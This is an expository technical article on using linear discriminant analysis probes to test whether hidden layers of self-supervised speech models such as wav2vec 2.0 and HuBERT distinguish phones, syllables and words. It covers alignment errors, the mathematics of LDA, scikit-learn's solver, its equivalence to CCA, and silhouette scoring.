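# Linear discriminant probes for phones, syllables and words in speech models

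## Speech models, speech units and the vectors a probe receives

Linear discriminant probes test whether a hidden layer of a speech model distinguishes one phone, syllable or word from another. In this field, a speech model is a neural network trained on audio, mostly without transcripts. It passes a recording through a series of hidden layers, each of which turns the sound into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. To learn whether the fifth layer distinguishes [t] from [d], a researcher collects many recordings of both sounds, takes the fifth layer's vectors for them, and fits a simple statistical model, the probe, to separate the two groups. If the probe also separates recordings that weren't used to fit it, the layer carries the distinction in a form that a simple model can use.

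Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is one such model. It finds directions that maximize the separation between groups relative to the spread within each group. These directions depend on the input vectors and labels, which come from many processing steps.

### wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT

Most of the research concerns two designs. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) described the older one. Its first part is a stack of seven convolutional layers, which slide short filters along the sound wave and produce a vector of 512 numbers about every 20 milliseconds. Each vector depends on only 25 milliseconds of sound. The second part is a Transformer, a network in which every position can use information from every other position in the recording. The base-size version has 12 Transformer layers, each of which produces a vector of 768 numbers for every 20-millisecond step, or frame.

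Training masks about 49% of the frames before they enter the Transformer, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each masked frame, the network has to pick the correct target from 101 candidates. The other 100 are distractors from other masked frames of the same utterance. The targets are combinations of entries from codebooks (lists of typical vectors that the model also learns), not letters or phones.

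HuBERT has the same architecture and also fills in masked frames, but its targets come from a separate clustering step. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first grouped all frames into 100 clusters by their MFCCs, a compact summary of the spectrum, and trained a first-iteration model to predict the cluster numbers. They then grouped the vectors from that model's sixth Transformer layer into 500 clusters and trained a new model from scratch on the new labels. The name HuBERT usually refers to this second iteration.

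Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, write the two training losses in one form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, e_{c'})/\tau)}$$

Here x is the model's output for a masked frame, e_c is the vector of the correct target, sim is cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss penalizes wrong candidates that score close to the correct one. The candidate set C contains every label in HuBERT, whereas in wav2vec 2.0 it contains only the correct target and the distractors. The wav2vec 2.0 loss also has a term that encourages even use of the codebook.

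Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ both in their loss and in whether a second round of training refines the targets, so comparing the two models alone cannot show which difference matters. To separate these factors, Huo and Dunbar trained a HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss. They found that the number of training rounds, not the loss, accounted for how strongly the late layers correlated with phone and word identity.

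In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six base-size models on Dutch, two for each of the three variants, with different random starting values. All six learned from the same 831 hours of speech: 537 from the Spoken Dutch Corpus (conversations, interviews, news and reading), 211 of audiobooks and 83 of short sentences read aloud. The non-speech baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 model that another group had trained on 900 hours of environmental sound, so any structure it shows for Dutch syllables cannot come from training on speech.

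### Phones, syllables and words

A phone is a speech sound category, such as [t] or the long vowel [aː]. One recorded occurrence of a phone, syllable or word is a token. A syllable form is a syllable defined by its sequence of phones, such as Dutch [draː] or [stər]. A syllable type is the pattern of consonants (C) and vowels (V) that many syllable forms share. Long vowels and diphthongs count as two Vs, so [draː], [sxaː] and [proː] all belong to the type CCVV, while [stər] belongs to CCVC.

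A word form is a particular spoken word, whatever it means in context. The Dutch singular *brigade* and its plural *brigaden* have the same phonetic transcription, so they are one word form. A part of speech is a grammatical class, such as noun (*huis*, "house") or verb (*loopt*, "walks").

Each phone, syllable form or word form is a single form, so a probe may be able to group its tokens by acoustic resemblance alone. All tokens of [stər], for example, consist of the same sounds in the same order. Syllable types and parts of speech are classes that contain several forms. [sxaː] and [proː] are both CCVV, although they have no phone in common. If the test uses forms that were absent from the fitting, as the Dutch study does for both syllable types and parts of speech, the probe has to rely on something that different-sounding forms share.

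In Dutch, though, a syllable type can be tied to a particular vowel. The five CV forms in the study, [də], [tə], [xə], [bə] and [lə], all contain schwa, the neutral vowel, and so do all five CCV forms. The reason is that Dutch syllables, linguists generally assume, cannot end in a short full vowel, as Schiller, Meyer and colleagues (1996) explain in *A Comparison of Lexeme and Speech Syllables in Dutch*. A probe can therefore recognise a CV syllable partly by its vowel, even in a form that was not in its training data.

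For their analysis, de Heer Kloots and colleagues used audiobook recordings from Multilingual LibriSpeech, a public collection. The recordings are all of one male reader and were not in the models' training data.

| Unit | Categories | Tokens per category | Total tokens | Kind of category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 37 | 50 | 1,850 | single form |
| Syllable form | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | single form |
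| Syllable type | 20 | 100 (5 syllable forms × 20) | 2,000 | class of forms |
| Word form | 250 | 10 | 2,500 | single form |
| Part of speech | 4 | 150 (50 word forms × 3) | 600 | class of forms |

The phones are 21 consonants and 16 vowels. Both syllable analyses use the same 100 syllable forms, all taken from words of more than one syllable so that a syllable is never a whole word. The parts of speech are noun, verb, adjective and adverb. Each category has as many tokens as the categories it is compared with, which keeps common sounds and words from outweighing rare ones.

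### From recording to labelled vector

The first step is forced alignment, in which a program takes a recording and its text and finds the start and end times of each word and phone. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used WebMAUS, the web version of the Munich aligner MAUS. According to LMU Munich's *The Munich Automatic Segmentation System MAUS*, the program cleans the text and spells out numerals, then converts each word to a standard pronunciation. It uses these pronunciations to build a network of possible variants, each with a probability, and searches for the path that best fits the audio.

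For a subset of the words, the researchers took syllable divisions from a separate source, CELEX, a lexical database that covers Dutch. CELEX shows how phones group into syllables, and the aligner provides the times.

The researchers then run the whole audiobook segment through the model and keep only the frames that fall between the start and end of the unit. Finally they average those frames, a step known as mean-pooling. If the unit begins at frame s and covers n frames, and h_t is the layer's vector at frame t, the probe receives

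$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1} h_t$$

together with a label such as [aː] or CCVV. The words in the word-form set last 538 milliseconds on average and contain about six phones. So a typical word covers 27 frames and a typical phone four or five, and in both cases the outcome is a single vector of 768 numbers. The researchers repeat this for the output of the convolutional part (512 numbers), for its projection into the Transformer's space, and for each of the 12 Transformer layers.

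Huo and Dunbar average the frame vectors over a whole word, but for a phone they average only the middle third of its frames, where neighbouring sounds have the least influence.

### Errors in the labels and limits of the sample

Aligners place most boundaries well. The most widely used is the Montreal Forced Aligner. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that it misses hand-marked phone boundaries by an average of 11.6 milliseconds in read English and 15.3 in conversation. Its developers, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), report mean errors below 15 milliseconds for English, Japanese and Korean in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*. Errors of this size are somewhat more than half a frame. A phone of four or five frames can easily gain or lose one at an edge, and then a fifth or a quarter of its average may come from the neighbouring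 sound. The same error hardly matters for a word of 27 frames.

The mean also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) reports that the same aligner puts 64.2% of word boundaries in telephone conversations within 20 milliseconds, but that its average error is 36.5 milliseconds because a few boundaries are far off. A badly misplaced boundary gives the vector for one sound the label of another.

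None of these numbers is for WebMAUS or for Dutch. *Signal processing via web services* (Kisler, Schiel and Sloetjes, 2012), by the makers of WebMAUS, cites a test on spontaneous German in which the program reached about 97% of the agreement that three trained phoneticians reached among themselves. The program fails where the audio departs from the text. *Phonetic alignment* (Institute for Language Sciences Labs, 2022), a guide from Utrecht, gives the example of a Shylock monologue interrupted by other voices. The program still forced the expected sounds onto the signal and got two passages wrong. An audiobook with one reader should contain few such mismatches.

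The aligner can also assign the wrong phone label. In the American conversations that Chu and colleagues used, 58.7% of word tokens are pronounced differently from their dictionary form. The phone sequences that aligners derived from the words differed from hand transcriptions by 26 to 36%. Part of this difference comes from convention, since hand transcribers may mark the silent closure before a [b] as a separate segment and dictionaries do not. Labels for the Dutch audiobooks are probably more accurate, because people speak more carefully when reading aloud than in conversation and because the Munich aligner allows for pronunciation variants. But the Dutch study used WebMAUS Basic, which does not let users change the standard pronunciation from which the variants are derived.

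CELEX adds some uncertainty because it divides words in isolation and its Dutch material is entirely written. In running speech, a final consonant can move to the next word, and unstressed vowels are reduced. Schiller and colleagues estimated the effect by applying rules of connected speech to a newspaper corpus. Syllable frequencies before and after were very highly correlated, though syllables in connected speech tended to have more complex patterns. This supports CELEX's inventory of syllables more than its division of any particular token. In some words, the boundary is a convention even without these effects. For example, in the analysis Schiller and colleagues adopt, the [k] of *lekker* (tasty) belongs to both syllables.

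Label errors mostly lower a probe's score, because they group different sounds under one label. They distort comparisons between categories more than comparisons between layers, since every layer has the same labels and boundaries.

The effect of duration is harder to judge. Averaging removes the number of frames from the vector, but the vector can still reflect duration indirectly. A CCCVCC syllable such as [strɑft] contributes many consonant frames and a CV syllable few, so their averages differ in ways that any acoustic model would capture. Word durations also vary widely, with a mean of 538 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 220. The non-speech baseline receives the same slices, with the same durations and alignment errors, so if a speech-trained model beats it, the difference must come from something more than duration. A probe fitted to duration alone would measure its effect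 more directly.

The choice of a single reader was deliberate, because hidden layers carry information about the voice as well as the words. Huo and Dunbar could measure voice information in the same models in which they measured phones. If one of several readers had supplied most tokens of a word, a probe could have identified the reader and appeared to find the word. Using one voice rules this out, but the scores then describe only one man reading aloud. They don't show whether an [aː] from a woman, or from a hurried conversation, would produce vectors close to his. In an earlier paper from the same group, *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fitted their phone probes to eight audiobook readers and six conversational speakers, and tested them on three others of each kind.

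### What the neighbouring sounds leave behind

A vector taken from running speech reflects more than the stretch it was taken from, because the Transformer combines a phone's frames with the rest of the segment before researchers extract them. The training task practically requires this, since a masked stretch of 299 milliseconds spans about three phones and the model can only fill it in by using the speech on either side.

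In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the context a single frame holds. They used the large English versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, a related model whose training data include spontaneous speech. The recordings came from TIMIT, a corpus of read English sentences, and VoxAngeles, a collection of single words from 95 languages that were not in the models' training data. Both corpora have phone boundaries marked by hand.

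Choi and colleagues' main test was vector arithmetic. If a layer represents voicing (vibration of the vocal cords) as a fixed direction, then the vector for [b] minus that for [d] plus that for [t] should be close to the vector for [p]. They counted an analogy as a success when the result was more similar to real tokens of the target phone than other phones are. The upper end of their similarity scale was the similarity between two tokens of the same phone. They ran 236 analogies on TIMIT and 468 on VoxAngeles.

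They first compared the average over a whole phone with its centre frame alone. The centre frame did as well, and often better. Phones are therefore separable without averaging, at least by this measure, and the extra frames may even make them harder to separate.

Next they used the same centre frames to test for information about the surrounding phones, such as whether the consonant before a vowel was voiced. In the later layers, analogies worked for the previous phone and the next one, but success fell to almost nothing two phones away. When Choi and colleagues looked for traces of a phone in the frames around it, WavLM gave the clearest pattern, HuBERT gave a similar one on TIMIT and a weaker one on VoxAngeles, and wav2vec 2.0 did poorly on both.

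If a frame held one general signal for voicing, that signal would not show whether the current phone or the previous one was voiced. Choi and colleagues computed a separate voicing vector for each position. The vector for the current phone is the mean of all centre frames in voiced phones minus the mean in voiceless ones. The vector for the previous phone is calculated the same way, but with the frames grouped by whether the previous phone is voiced. They did this for eight features, including nasality and vowel height. Vectors for different positions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine close to zero. Across all three models and all layers, vectors from the same position were more similar to each other than vectors from different positions were.

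Two unrelated directions in these models' 1,024-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so a low cosine alone would be unremarkable. It is informative here because the vectors describe the same property and because the pattern of similarities among the eight features repeats at each position. The vectors get shorter with distance, but the pattern persists even two phones away, where the analogies fail. In WavLM's last layer, the change from "next phone" to "current phone" also occurs at the hand-marked boundary. The context in a frame thus seems to follow the phones rather than a window of fixed width.

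The effect of neighbouring sounds on an LDA probe depends on how varied they are. When a phone occurs in many contexts, the traces of its neighbours differ between tokens and add spread within the category, but mostly in directions that a linear projection can discard. When the contexts are regular, the probe can use them to help identify the phone. Dutch [ŋ], for example, never begins a word and nearly always follows a short vowel, so a probe could identify it partly from the vowel. The same can happen with rare syllables. If the tokens of [strɑft] come mainly from *gestraft* and *bestraft* (both "punished"), nearly all of them follow a schwa, and taking syllables only from longer words does not prevent this.

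Context can also preserve information about the order of phones, which averaging over frames would otherwise remove. Dutch *kat* (cat) and *tak* (branch) contain the same three phones. If each frame described only its own phone, the two words' averages would differ only because speakers pronounce [k] and [t] slightly differently at the start and end of a word. The averages differ more when each frame also carries information about the sounds before and after it. A probe that separates the two words may therefore be relying on context within the word, which is legitimate evidence about the word form, but a probe that relies on neighbouring words is not measuring the word form.

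Researchers can reduce the influence of the surrounding speech by choosing tokens so that all categories have similar neighbours. They can also cut the unit out of the audio before running the model. This removes the neighbours' influence on the Transformer, but not their effect on how the unit was pronounced. It also leaves the model with an input of perhaps 90 milliseconds, while the Dutch models were trained only on audio of two seconds or longer.

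## How LDA finds its directions, and why there are at most N minus one

Ronald Fisher introduced linear discriminant analysis in *The Use of Multiple Measurements in Taxonomic Problems* (1936) to tell species of iris apart by four measurements of their flowers. C. R. Rao extended it to any number of groups in *The Utilization of Multiple Measurements in Problems of Biological Classification* (1948). A speech probe applies the same calculation to tokens, using the 768 numbers of a hidden layer as the measurements.

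A direction in the layer's space is a list of 768 weights, w. A token's position along that direction is a single number, wᵀv, found by multiplying each number in the token's vector v by its weight and adding up the products.

### The ratio that LDA maximizes

Suppose that n tokens fall into N categories, with n_k tokens in category k. Let v_i be the vector of token i, m_k the mean vector of category k, and m the mean of all n tokens. The within-class scatter adds up the deviations of tokens from the mean of their own category:

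$$S_W = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{i \in k}(v_i-m_k)(v_i-m_k)^\top$$

The between-class scatter adds up the deviations of the category means from the overall mean, and counts each mean once for every token in its category:

$$S_B = \sum_{k=1}^{N} n_k\,(m_k-m)(m_k-m)^\top$$

Each of these is a table of 768 by 768 numbers. Along a direction w, the squared distances of the tokens from their own category's mean add up to wᵀS_W w. The squared distances of the category means from the overall mean add up to wᵀS_B w. LDA maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter:

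$$J(w)=\frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

Only the direction of w matters, because doubling all its weights multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four. At the maximum the derivative of J is zero, which after rearranging gives

$$S_B\, w = \lambda\, S_W\, w, \qquad \lambda = J(w)$$

and, if S_W has an inverse,

$$S_W^{-1} S_B\, w = \lambda\, w$$

This is an eigenvalue problem. Its solutions, the eigenvectors, are the directions that the matrix S_W⁻¹S_B scales without turning, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. The eigenvalue also equals the ratio J for that direction, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the best single direction. The eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue has the highest ratio among directions that are uncorrelated with the best one within categories, and so on. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the discriminant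 subspace.

Standard linear algebra solves the problem directly, with no learning rate or random starting point, so the same tokens and labels always give the same subspace.

S_W pools the spread of all categories into one matrix. scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* explains that LDA, when used as a classifier, assumes that each category's tokens are normally distributed and that all these distributions have the same shape. Maximizing the ratio doesn't require either assumption. But if tokens of [s] vary mainly in one set of directions and tokens of [aː] in another, S_W averages the two patterns and fits neither very well.

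### The same procedure as a rescaling

A more intuitive method gives the same directions. The tokens of each category form a cloud of points, long in some directions and thin in others. LDA first squeezes the long directions and stretches the thin ones until the clouds are, on average, equally wide in every direction. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the category means alone. PCA finds the direction in which the means vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on.

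In symbols, the rescaling multiplies every vector by S_W^(−1/2), which turns the within-class scatter into the identity matrix. Writing w = S_W^(−1/2)u turns the eigenvalue problem into

$$S_W^{-1/2}\, S_B\, S_W^{-1/2}\, u = \lambda\, u$$

The matrix on the left is the scatter of the rescaled category means, so its eigenvectors u are the principal directions of those means. The eigenvectors are at right angles to each other in the rescaled space, but the corresponding directions w in the layer's original space usually aren't.

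Because of the rescaling, LDA's result does not depend on how much a layer stretches or compresses different directions. If an invertible matrix A turns every vector v into Av, then S_W becomes AS_W Aᵀ and S_B becomes AS_B Aᵀ. The weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w then give the same ratio that w gave before, so the eigenvalues stay the same. Two layers that differ only by such a transformation get the same LDA result, even if a distinction accounts for most of the variation in one and hardly any in the other.

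### An example with two categories

Take two categories of equal size in a space with two axes. Within each category the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two axes are uncorrelated. The category means differ by 5 along the first axis and by 2 along the second.

PCA on all the tokens, without their labels, picks a direction within 1.4 degrees of the first axis, because 98% of the total variance lies along that axis. But the two categories overlap heavily there, because their means differ by only 5 and the standard deviation is 10. Along the second axis, their means differ by 2, which is two standard deviations.

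With two categories, S_B w always points along the difference between the means, so the solution has a simple form. If Σ is the within-class covariance (S_W divided by the number of tokens) and δ is the difference between the means, then

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(\tfrac{5}{100},\ \tfrac{2}{1}\right) = (0.05,\ 2)$$

This is almost the second axis. The squared separation, which is the squared distance between the means in units of the within-class variance, is

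$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{25}{100} + \frac{4}{1} = 4.25$$

The table compares this with other choices. The last column gives the share of tokens that fall on the wrong side of the midpoint if both categories are normally distributed.

| Direction | Squared separation | Tokens on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| First axis (close to PCA's choice) | 0.25 | 40% |
| Straight line from one mean to the other | 0.34 | 39% |
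| Second axis | 4.00 | 16% |
| LDA | 4.25 | 15% |

The straight line between the means separates the classes little better than the first axis does, because it runs mostly in the noisy direction. LDA does slightly better than the second axis alone because the first still contains a little information. It can be risky to reduce a layer to its largest principal components before fitting LDA. In this example, keeping only the largest component would lose nearly all of the distinction between the classes.

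Each mean lies half of δ from the overall mean, so the eigenvalue is a quarter of the squared separation, or 1.06. The variance between the categories is therefore about as large as the variance within them.

### Why there are at most N minus one directions

Applying S_B to any direction gives a combination of the N deviations m_k − m. These deviations are not independent of each other. Weighted by the number of tokens, they add up to zero:

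$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} n_k\,(m_k-m) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} n_k m_k - n\,m = n\,m - n\,m = 0$$

Any N − 1 of the deviations therefore determine the last one. All N lie in a space of at most N − 1 dimensions, so S_B has rank at most N − 1. Multiplying S_B by S_W⁻¹ doesn't change its rank, so S_W⁻¹S_B has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Along any direction with an eigenvalue of zero, all the category means coincide.

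Two points always lie on a line and three always lie on a plane. In the same way, N class means lie in a space of at most N minus one dimensions. A nearest-mean classifier loses nothing by keeping only these dimensions. According to scikit-learn's guide, this is because, in the rescaled space, the part of a token's vector that lies outside the space of the means adds the same amount to its distance from every mean, so it can't change which one is nearest.

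In the Dutch study, de Heer Kloots and colleagues always used the full N − 1 dimensions, which gives 36 directions for 37 phones, 99 for 100 syllable forms, 19 for 20 syllable types, 249 for 250 word forms and 3 for four parts of speech. These numbers follow from the list of labels, so they are not findings about the model. The non-speech baseline also gets 36 directions for the phones. A network with random weights would too, as would a speech model whose tokens had their labels shuffled, because the means of 37 random groups never coincide exactly. The layer's 768 dimensions would set the limit only if there were more than 769 categories.

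In the two syllable analyses, grouping the same syllable forms into types reduces the number of directions from 99 to 19. It also moves the difference between [sxaː] and [proː] from the between-class scatter to the within-class scatter, because both syllables now have the label CCVV. LDA then searches for directions in which the two syllables resemble each other.

The 36 directions for phones together describe how the 37 phone means are arranged, so the directions don't each correspond to one phone. One direction may distinguish vowels from consonants, and another may mix several phonetic properties.

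### What the eigenvalues add

The eigenvalues can show how many of these directions separate the categories well. An eigenvalue of 4 means that the variance between categories is four times the variance within them along that direction. If five of the 36 eigenvalues for phones were large and the rest close to zero, the phones would differ in about five ways that stand out from the variation within each phone. If the eigenvalues declined slowly, the layer would spread the distinctions over many directions.

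The size of an eigenvalue also depends on how many categories a direction separates, which makes it hard to choose a cutoff. Consider a set of 37 equally frequent phones, 16 of them vowels. Suppose that a direction places all vowels at one point and all consonants at another, four within-class standard deviations away. Its eigenvalue is

$$\lambda = \frac{16}{37}\cdot\frac{21}{37}\cdot 4^2 \approx 3.9$$

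Now suppose that another direction places [t] and [d] four standard deviations apart and all other phones halfway between them. It distinguishes [t] from [d] just as well as the first distinguishes vowels from consonants, with about 2% of tokens on the wrong side. But only two of the 37 means are away from the centre, and each by only two standard deviations:

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{37}\cdot 2^2 \approx 0.2$$

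A researcher who dismissed all eigenvalues below 1 as noise would miss a nearly complete separation of two phones.

Noise also produces nonzero eigenvalues, especially when there are few tokens relative to the number of dimensions. A better way to estimate how many directions separate the classes is to measure the ratio along each direction on held-out tokens and compare it with the ratio for shuffled labels.

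### What scikit-learn's default solver does

De Heer Kloots and colleagues fitted their projections with the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. According to the library's reference page, *LinearDiscriminantAnalysis*, the default output has N − 1 dimensions, or as many as the input if that is fewer. The default solver uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main axes of a table of numbers and how far the data extend along each. This lets the solver work directly from the tokens, without calculating S_W.

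The code in scikit-learn's *discriminant_analysis.py* rescales the data and then applies PCA to the category means. It subtracts the category mean from each token and divides each of the 768 numbers by its within-class standard deviation. A first SVD finds the axes of the remaining spread, and the solver rescales the data so that this spread has a variance of 1 along each axis. In the rescaled space, the solver weights each category mean by its number of tokens. A second SVD finds the principal directions of these weighted means and sorts the directions from most to least separation.

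The second SVD also removes any direction whose singular value is below one ten-thousandth of the largest. Eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of singular values, so this removes a direction only if its eigenvalue is less than one hundred-millionth of the largest. The rule therefore removes the direction whose singular value must be zero, but almost never removes any of the other N − 1, even if they barely separate the classes.

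The scaling of the output affects any score that relies on distances. Every output direction has a within-class variance of 1 on the training tokens, whatever its eigenvalue. The average squared distance of a training token from its own category's mean is therefore exactly 36 in the phone probe and 249 in the word probe, for every layer and every model. Layers can differ only in how far apart the means are and in how held-out tokens behave. A direction that separates nothing still adds as much within-class spread to the distances as the best one. If only 30 of the 249 word directions really separated the words, the other 219 would add noise to every distance and make the words look less distinct.

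These details come from the code as revised in July 2026, after the Dutch study. An earlier version may have divided the within-class variance by a slightly different number, which would only multiply all distances in the output by the same factor.

The reference page also describes an attribute that gives the share of the between-class variance in each output direction. These shares add up to 1 when the function keeps all directions, so they show the relative sizes of the eigenvalues but not their absolute sizes. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give the same shares as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, although the categories are far better separated in the first case. The eigenvalues are easy to recover from the output, because each equals the weighted variance of the projected training means along its direction.

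### When the within-class scatter has no inverse

The formula S_W⁻¹S_B requires the tokens to vary within their categories in every direction, which is impossible with too few tokens. The deviations within a category add up to zero, so a category with n_k tokens contributes at most n_k − 1 independent deviations. With n tokens in N categories, S_W therefore has rank at most n − N. For a layer with 768 dimensions, a researcher needs at least 768 more training tokens than categories.

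Four of the five Dutch analyses meet this condition. The exception is the part-of-speech analysis, which has only 480 training tokens in each split. With four categories, the rank of S_W is at most 476, so the training tokens do not vary within categories in at least 292 of the layer's 768 dimensions.

Some directions without within-class variation may separate the category means. Along such a direction, all training tokens of a category fall on a single point, a different point for each category, and the ratio J is infinite. Some versions of LDA are designed to find these directions. Scikit-learn's default solver discards them, because its first SVD keeps only axes with a singular value above 0.0001. The projection for parts of speech therefore uses at most 476 dimensions of a Transformer layer, and the training tokens determine which ones.

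Users may not notice when the solver discards such axes, because the current version gives no warning. An early version, preserved in the archive of the Linux distribution Debian as *lda.py*, issued the warning "Variables are collinear". The threshold for discarding an axis is also very low. After the initial scaling, the average variance along an axis is 1, but the solver keeps any axis with a variance just over 10⁻⁸. It then rescales that axis to the same variance as the others, which can make tiny chance variations in the sample prominent in the rescaled space.

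Shrinkage is a common remedy. It pulls the estimate of the within-class covariance towards a diagonal matrix, so that no direction has a variance close to zero. The default solver doesn't support shrinkage, so a researcher who wants both shrinkage and a projection has to use the "eigen" solver, which solves the eigenvalue problem for S_B and S_W directly.

### LDA as canonical correlation analysis

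Many studies of speech models use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure phone and word information. CCA takes two sets of measurements on the same items and finds a direction in each set so that positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, uncorrelated with the earlier ones. To use CCA with category labels, researchers turn each label into a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the token's category and 0 everywhere else.

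CCA with one-hot labels finds the same directions as LDA. A direction in the space of labels assigns one number to each category, so all tokens of that category get the same number. For a given direction w in the layer, the numbers that correlate best with the tokens' positions are the category means along w. The squared correlation ρ² is then the share of the total variance that lies between categories:

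$$\rho^2 = \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top (S_B+S_W)\, w} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This fraction increases with λ, so the same direction maximizes both. The later directions also match, because the LDA eigenvectors are uncorrelated both within categories and overall. In the two-category example, λ is 1.06, which gives ρ² = 0.52 and a correlation of 0.72.

*Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data* (Zhang and Gaynanova, 2018) proved a related result for two sets of measurements that are connected only through the category. The CCA directions for each set are its LDA directions, apart from their length, and each set contributes a factor of √(λ/(1+λ)) to the correlation. One-hot labels don't vary within a category, so their λ is infinite and their factor is 1, which leaves the formula above.

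As λ rises from 1 to 10, the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.95, but raising λ from 10 to 100 adds only 0.04. CCA therefore gives similar correlations for layers that all separate the categories well, even when their λ values differ widely.

The best-known CCA scores for speech are CCA-phone and CCA-word. *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) computed both for each layer of 11 models, using about 7,000 phone segments from 39 phones and about 7,000 word segments from 500 words. Like the Dutch probes, these scores use discriminant directions, at most 38 for the phones and 499 for the words.

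To keep the calculation stable, the researchers added a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix. Without it, the label covariance matrix would have no inverse, because the entries of a one-hot vector always add up to 1. In the layer's covariance matrix, the constant acts like shrinkage and moves the directions somewhat away from those of plain LDA. The researchers chose the constants on one tenth of the data, fitted the directions on eight tenths, and computed the score on the remaining tenth.

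The second qualification is that the score is a weighted average of the correlations. The method, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original data. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, notes that the method's original implementation takes the weights from whichever set has fewer dimensions. With 39 or 500 labels and a layer of 768 numbers, that would be the labels. As with LDA, the result would then not take into account how prominent a direction is in the layer.

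Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) preferred CCA to trained classifiers in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, partly because a classifier's design affects its score in ways that are hard to interpret. CCA is also faster. Comparing one wav2vec 2.0 layer with word labels by projection-weighted CCA took Pasad 4.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, and training a linear classifier took 85 seconds.

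### Why the top correlation is misleading

The strongest correlation, which belongs to the single best direction, can hide differences between layers when reported alone. Pasad tested this score on base and large versions of the self-supervised models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec. For both phone and word labels, the top correlation was high in every layer of all six models, and differences between layers appeared only when the average included more directions. When Pasad compared the layers with semantic attributes of words, which are graded values instead of one-hot labels, the top correlation followed the same pattern across layers as the other CCA scores.

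Pasad explains that a direction in the space of one-hot labels can single out one category, with a 1 for its tokens and a 0 for all others. The layer then needs only one direction that separates that category from the rest, so it could get a high top correlation by distinguishing one phone even if it confused all the others. Pasad concludes that the score is not valid for discrete labels.

A contrast between large groups probably produces a high correlation even more easily. If one of 37 equally frequent phones lies four standard deviations from all the others, λ is only 0.42 and the correlation 0.54, because so few tokens are involved. With the same distance between vowels and consonants, the correlation is 0.89. A single word among 500 equally frequent ones would have to lie about 44 standard deviations from the rest to reach 0.89. The high values in Pasad's results may therefore come mostly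 from contrasts between large groups of phones or words. Such contrasts are probably present in the sound itself, which would explain why even the earliest layers score well.

The same caution applies to the largest LDA eigenvalue and to plots of the first few directions. De Heer Kloots and colleagues illustrate their method by plotting test syllables along the top three of the 19 directions for syllable types. Types that overlap in such a plot may be well separated along the other 16, and clear clusters may reflect only a few broad contrasts.

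## Scoring separation: silhouettes, accuracy and untrained distances

A plot shows two or three discriminant directions, but comparing layers requires one number that covers every direction. De Heer Kloots and colleagues use the silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987. For each held-out token, the score compares the token's distance to its own category with its distance to the nearest other category.

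### A silhouette score by hand

Let a be a token's mean distance to the other tokens of its own category. Then take its mean distance to the tokens of each other category in turn, and let b be the smallest of these means. The token's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for a layer is the mean over all tokens. It lies between −1 and 1. According to scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, values near 0 indicate overlapping clusters, and negative values generally mean that a token resembles another cluster more than its own.

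Suppose three tokens of [t] lie at 0, 1 and 4 along one direction, and three tokens of [d] lie at 7, 8 and 9. The [t] at 4 is 4 and 3 away from the other two [t] tokens, so its mean distance to them is a = 3.5. It is 3, 4 and 5 away from the [d] tokens, so its mean distance to them is b = 4. Its silhouette is 0.5/4, or about 0.13.

| Token | Position | a | b | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [t] | 0 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 0.69 |
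| [t] | 1 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.71 |
| [t] | 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| [d] | 7 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| [d] | 8 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 0.84 |
| [d] | 9 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 0.80 |

The mean is 0.65. Adding tokens of [s] at 30 would not change any row, because b depends only on the nearest other category.

### Why not accuracy?

Classification accuracy is the share of held-out tokens that a classifier labels correctly. A classifier that picks the nearest category mean gets all six of these tokens right. If the [d] tokens moved ten units further away, accuracy would stay at 100%, but the silhouette score would rise to 0.87.

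The two measures can also disagree about a single token. If the [t] at 4 moved to 4.5, its silhouette would fall to −0.13, but it would still be closer to the mean of [t] than to the mean of [d]. The silhouette would be negative because the [t] tokens are more spread out than the [d] tokens. A low silhouette score therefore doesn't imply that a classifier would confuse the categories.

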